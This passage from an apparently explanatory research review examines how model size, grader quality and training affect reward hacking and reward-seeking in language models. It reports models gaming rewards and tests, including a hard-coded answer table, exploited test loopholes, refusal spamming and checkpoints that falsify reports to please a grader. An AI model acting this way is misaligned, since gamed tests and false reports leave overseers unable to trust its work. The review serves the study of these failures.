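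This comparison doesn't isolate one kind of compute, because the models came from different developers and differed in many ways. A cleaner comparison in the same paper follows agents as they keep revising their programs. Extra revisions did not reliably shrink the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. In one run, an agent wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program then chose a 2,900-line table of stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Because the search program selected versions by their visible score, more search made the final product worse.

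### Less hacking in larger image models

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the clean design. The team trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model family that takes images and text, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The crudest reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. A better one also gave credit for keywords from a reference answer. A third added credit for mentioning things in the image, again by matching keywords. A much larger model then judged which answers were reward hacking, such as refusing a harmless question.

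| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With answer keywords | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With image keywords too | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward. Under the crudest reward, however, nearly all of the decrease came before 8 billion parameters, and the next fourfold increase in size lowered the rate by less than one percentage point. That reward was still unsafe to use with the largest model, because the judge rated 54.9% of the model's answers as worse than its answers before reinforcement learning. Under the reward with answer keywords, the judge rated 26.4% as worse.

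The benefit of size also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test on the three smaller models, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. The hacking rate was 67–68% at every size with the RLOO algorithm, but with DAPO it fell from 67.2% to 45.5% as the models grew. Yao and colleagues think RLOO transmits an extreme reward to the model more efficiently, which would mean that it pushed the models harder towards the phrase.

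### The same rate of false progress at three sizes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do. A grader model decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of the criteria that it credited. A panel of three stronger models checked the grader, and a credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it.

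The researchers compared each checkpoint with the one 25 training steps earlier and measured the share of newly credited criteria that the grader had credited wrongly. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, this share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, to nearly two thirds, at all three model sizes (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters). The panel still judged the larger models' answers to be better. Both results can hold because the measure covers only recent gains, and a larger model may already meet more of the criteria properly.

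Mahmoud and colleagues ran each size only once and trained the larger models for slightly fewer steps, so they could have missed a modest effect of size. The choice of grader mattered much more than model size. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of medical criteria, compared with 83% for GPT-4o-mini. With this stronger grader, the false share stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend, but they tested this only at 7 billion parameters.

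Even the stronger grader couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. When the three judges used the rubric, they preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

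Training at 7 billion parameters led the graders to give credit wrongly more often, but the kinds of error hardly changed. Common errors included accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion and crediting a claim the answer never made. The mix of errors was similar with both graders, which suggests that with extra training the model exploited the same weaknesses more often but didn't find new ones.

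In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) also found little benefit from size. They trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid worlds that had a visible reward and a hidden measure of safe behaviour. The gap between the two persisted at every scale.

In the same study, GPT-5-mini did somewhat better in a grid-world boat race when given more reasoning time. Its hidden score rose from 12.7 at medium effort to 21.2 at high effort, against an estimated maximum of about 45. At medium effort it got stuck moving back and forth between two squares, which the researchers call an exploit. But its visible score was only 9.4, while a different model that completed laps got 24.1. Because the loop was a poor strategy by both measures, the improvement is weak evidence that reasoning reduces reward hacking.

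### When only the larger models find the loophole

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found much more reward hacking in larger models. They trained coding models on competition problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three deliberate loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. They counted a solution as a hack if it passed at least 80% of these tests but no more than about 10% of the complete set. With the same training budget, hacks made up 8% of solutions from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion.

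Beigi and colleagues call this a threshold, but three model sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steady rise. The comparison may also mix a base model with an instruction-tuned one (trained further to follow requests), because the 7-billion-parameter result matches the one they give for a base model and the 14-billion-parameter result matches the one for an instruction-tuned model. Two of the three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters hacked more than 48% of the time, so instruction tuning might explain some of the increase from 7 to 14 billion.

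The smallest model seems to have lacked the understanding needed to cheat. After training, the researchers showed each model examples of hacks and asked whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The smallest model gave clear answers to all three questions for 10% of the examples, compared with 62% and 78% for the two larger models.

The same study also shows the effect of longer training. The 14-billion-parameter model's score on the complete tests rose to 49% near step 100, then fell to 12% as its score on the incomplete tests reached 86%. Sustained hacking began only around step 164, so someone who stopped training early would have missed it, as with box surfing in the hide-and-seek experiment.

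The researchers then copied the model at about step 180, when 40% of its solutions were hacks, and trained the copy with the complete tests as its reward. The hacking rate fell to 3%. When they restored the flawed reward, the rate passed 25% after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The correct reward had made the exploit rare but had not removed it from the model's effective hypothesis class.

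### Why the results disagree

Larger models are better at both the intended task and finding tricks. Which effect matters more probably depends on how hard the trick is to find. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the main trick was to refuse, which even the smallest model could do. Increasing model size mainly helped the models give proper answers. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the trick required some knowledge of testing software. The smallest model rarely found it, while the larger ones learned to use it.

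How much more reward a model earns by cheating than by doing the task properly also matters. The 14-billion-parameter coding model never averaged more than 49% on the complete tests, so cheating could raise its reward a lot. Yao and colleagues' stress test was even more extreme. Only the refusal phrase earned a positive reward, so a stronger model's ability to answer questions well would not have helped.

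This explanation fits the studies, but none of them tested it. A test would need to vary both the difficulty of the trick and the size of the model.

The studies also differed in training pressure, as *SpecBench* gave finished models a task without further training, while the others trained models directly on the flawed reward. *SpecBench* cites a separate benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. A model that rarely cheats when first given a task may therefore cheat much more after training on that task.

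Adding information to the reward also may not fix a poor grader, even for a larger model. Rewarding keywords about the image increased hacking at all four model sizes, because a model could name objects without using them in its reasoning. In a separate chart task, Yao and colleagues had a capable model check the visual evidence, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

Longer tasks can cancel out the benefit of a stronger model. In *SpecBench*, the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, but the worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. People tend to give stronger models longer tasks, so hacking could become more common in practice even if it becomes rarer on any given task.

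### Gaps the researchers already knew about

Nearly all of these exploits used gaps built into the researchers' own description of the task. Yao and colleagues wrote a reward that favoured refusals, and Beigi and colleagues planted their three loopholes. The grid worlds were designed so that the hidden score differed from the visible one. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learn to exploit loopholes, and its four games were also built around known vulnerabilities.

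*SpecBench* leaves combinations of features out of the visible tests by design. The table of stored answers was also predictable, since the agent could see a fixed set of test programs and had a working compiler to generate the answers.

The weak medical grader is a less clear case. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues had measured how often it credited criteria that the panel rejected, so they knew it was too generous. They did not know which answers it would wrongly credit, and couldn't have deduced this from the rubrics. The models learned something about the grader that its users had not specified, though the grader's mistakes were of fairly ordinary kinds. By contrast, the low weight given to errors was a gap built into the rubrics.

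These studies therefore measure how scale affects models' use of known kinds of flaws. They provide little evidence about whether larger models find regularities that nobody had considered.

### Whether training makes models seek reward

A model can exploit a flawed reward through habit, without representing the grader. Or it might infer what the grader rewards and act on that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The distinction matters for the dispute between Cohen and his critics over whether an advanced agent would care about its reward.

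Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader preferred a certain coding style and that users preferred the opposite. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. If f is the coding style, the grader gap is

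rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the users prefer f.

A model that uses the style 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second has a gap of 50 percentage points. A model that is unaffected by either preference has a gap of zero, and one that follows the users' preference has a negative gap. The researchers ran the same comparison with the developer or a fictional EU regulation in place of the users.

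They applied the method to several checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, which had no safety training. The grader gap tended to be larger in later checkpoints. The gap between two authorities other than the grader stayed near zero, so the models had not just become more responsive to everyone's preferences. In tests of honesty, whether the late checkpoint would break a promise or falsify a report also depended much more on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded.

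Højmark and colleagues checked the method on a model that other researchers had trained to hack its reward. On one coding style, its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The method also correctly identified which authority each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

The o3 result is good evidence that more reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, because the checkpoints all came from one run. It doesn't show that this always happens. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

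Developers' system cards for new models don't yet settle the question either. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. They also cite the card for Claude Fable 5, which reports that the model increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward. Neither finding is a rate of reward hacking measured across model sizes or amounts of training, so neither can be compared with the results above.

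### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Training can strengthen a trait that it doesn't directly reward, as long as the trait tends to occur with success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a simple simulated learner, where traits correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated ones became rarer. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, models mathematically when reasoning about the grader would spread this way.

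A simplified version of the model shows the main idea. Let p be the share of attempts in which a system reasons about its grader, and let g be how much more often those attempts succeed than others. A standard training update raises the log-odds of this reasoning by

α · p(1 − p) · g,

where α is the learning rate. Rare habits spread slowly because the system seldom tries them. When p is small, each update lowers 1/p by about αg.

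The advantage g doesn't last, because the system also gets better at each task without thinking about the grader. If g starts at g₀ and shrinks at a rate k, training can lower 1/p by a total of about αg₀/k. If this total is 100, reward-seeking takes over when it starts in 2% of attempts (1/p = 50), but not when it starts in 0.1% (1/p = 1,000). Once the advantage has disappeared, more training in the same environment doesn't make reward-seeking more common.

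More environments do help if the habit carries over between them. With N environments, and a fraction c of each environment's effect carrying over to each of the others, the total becomes

[1 + (N − 1)c] · αg₀/k.

If c is 0.1, a habit that starts in 0.1% of attempts takes over with roughly 90 environments. A habit ten times rarer needs about 1,000. The original post's more detailed simulations show a similar pattern, with the required number of environments forming a nearly straight line against the starting share on log-log axes.

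Keeping the total amount of training fixed doesn't necessarily remove this effect. Each environment then gets fewer attempts, so the model improves more slowly at skills specific to that environment, but it still practices reasoning about the grader in every environment. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test qualitative arguments like this one.

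The post predicts that more varied training favours reward-seeking, but its simplified version assumes that skills don't carry over between environments. The more they do, the faster the advantage of reward-seeking disappears. The post also assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average, and that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader doesn't help a system that does think about it. The post calls some of these assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them on small language models. One commenter objected that if reward-seeking works only by drawing on ordinary skill, training should just develop that skill, since thinking about the grader takes extra effort.

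If the model is right, the effect of more compute will depend on how developers use it. A longer run on the same coding problems might add little reward-seeking, while the same compute spread over many kinds of task could add a lot. The o3 and Olmo results can't test this, because neither experiment varied only the range of training environments.
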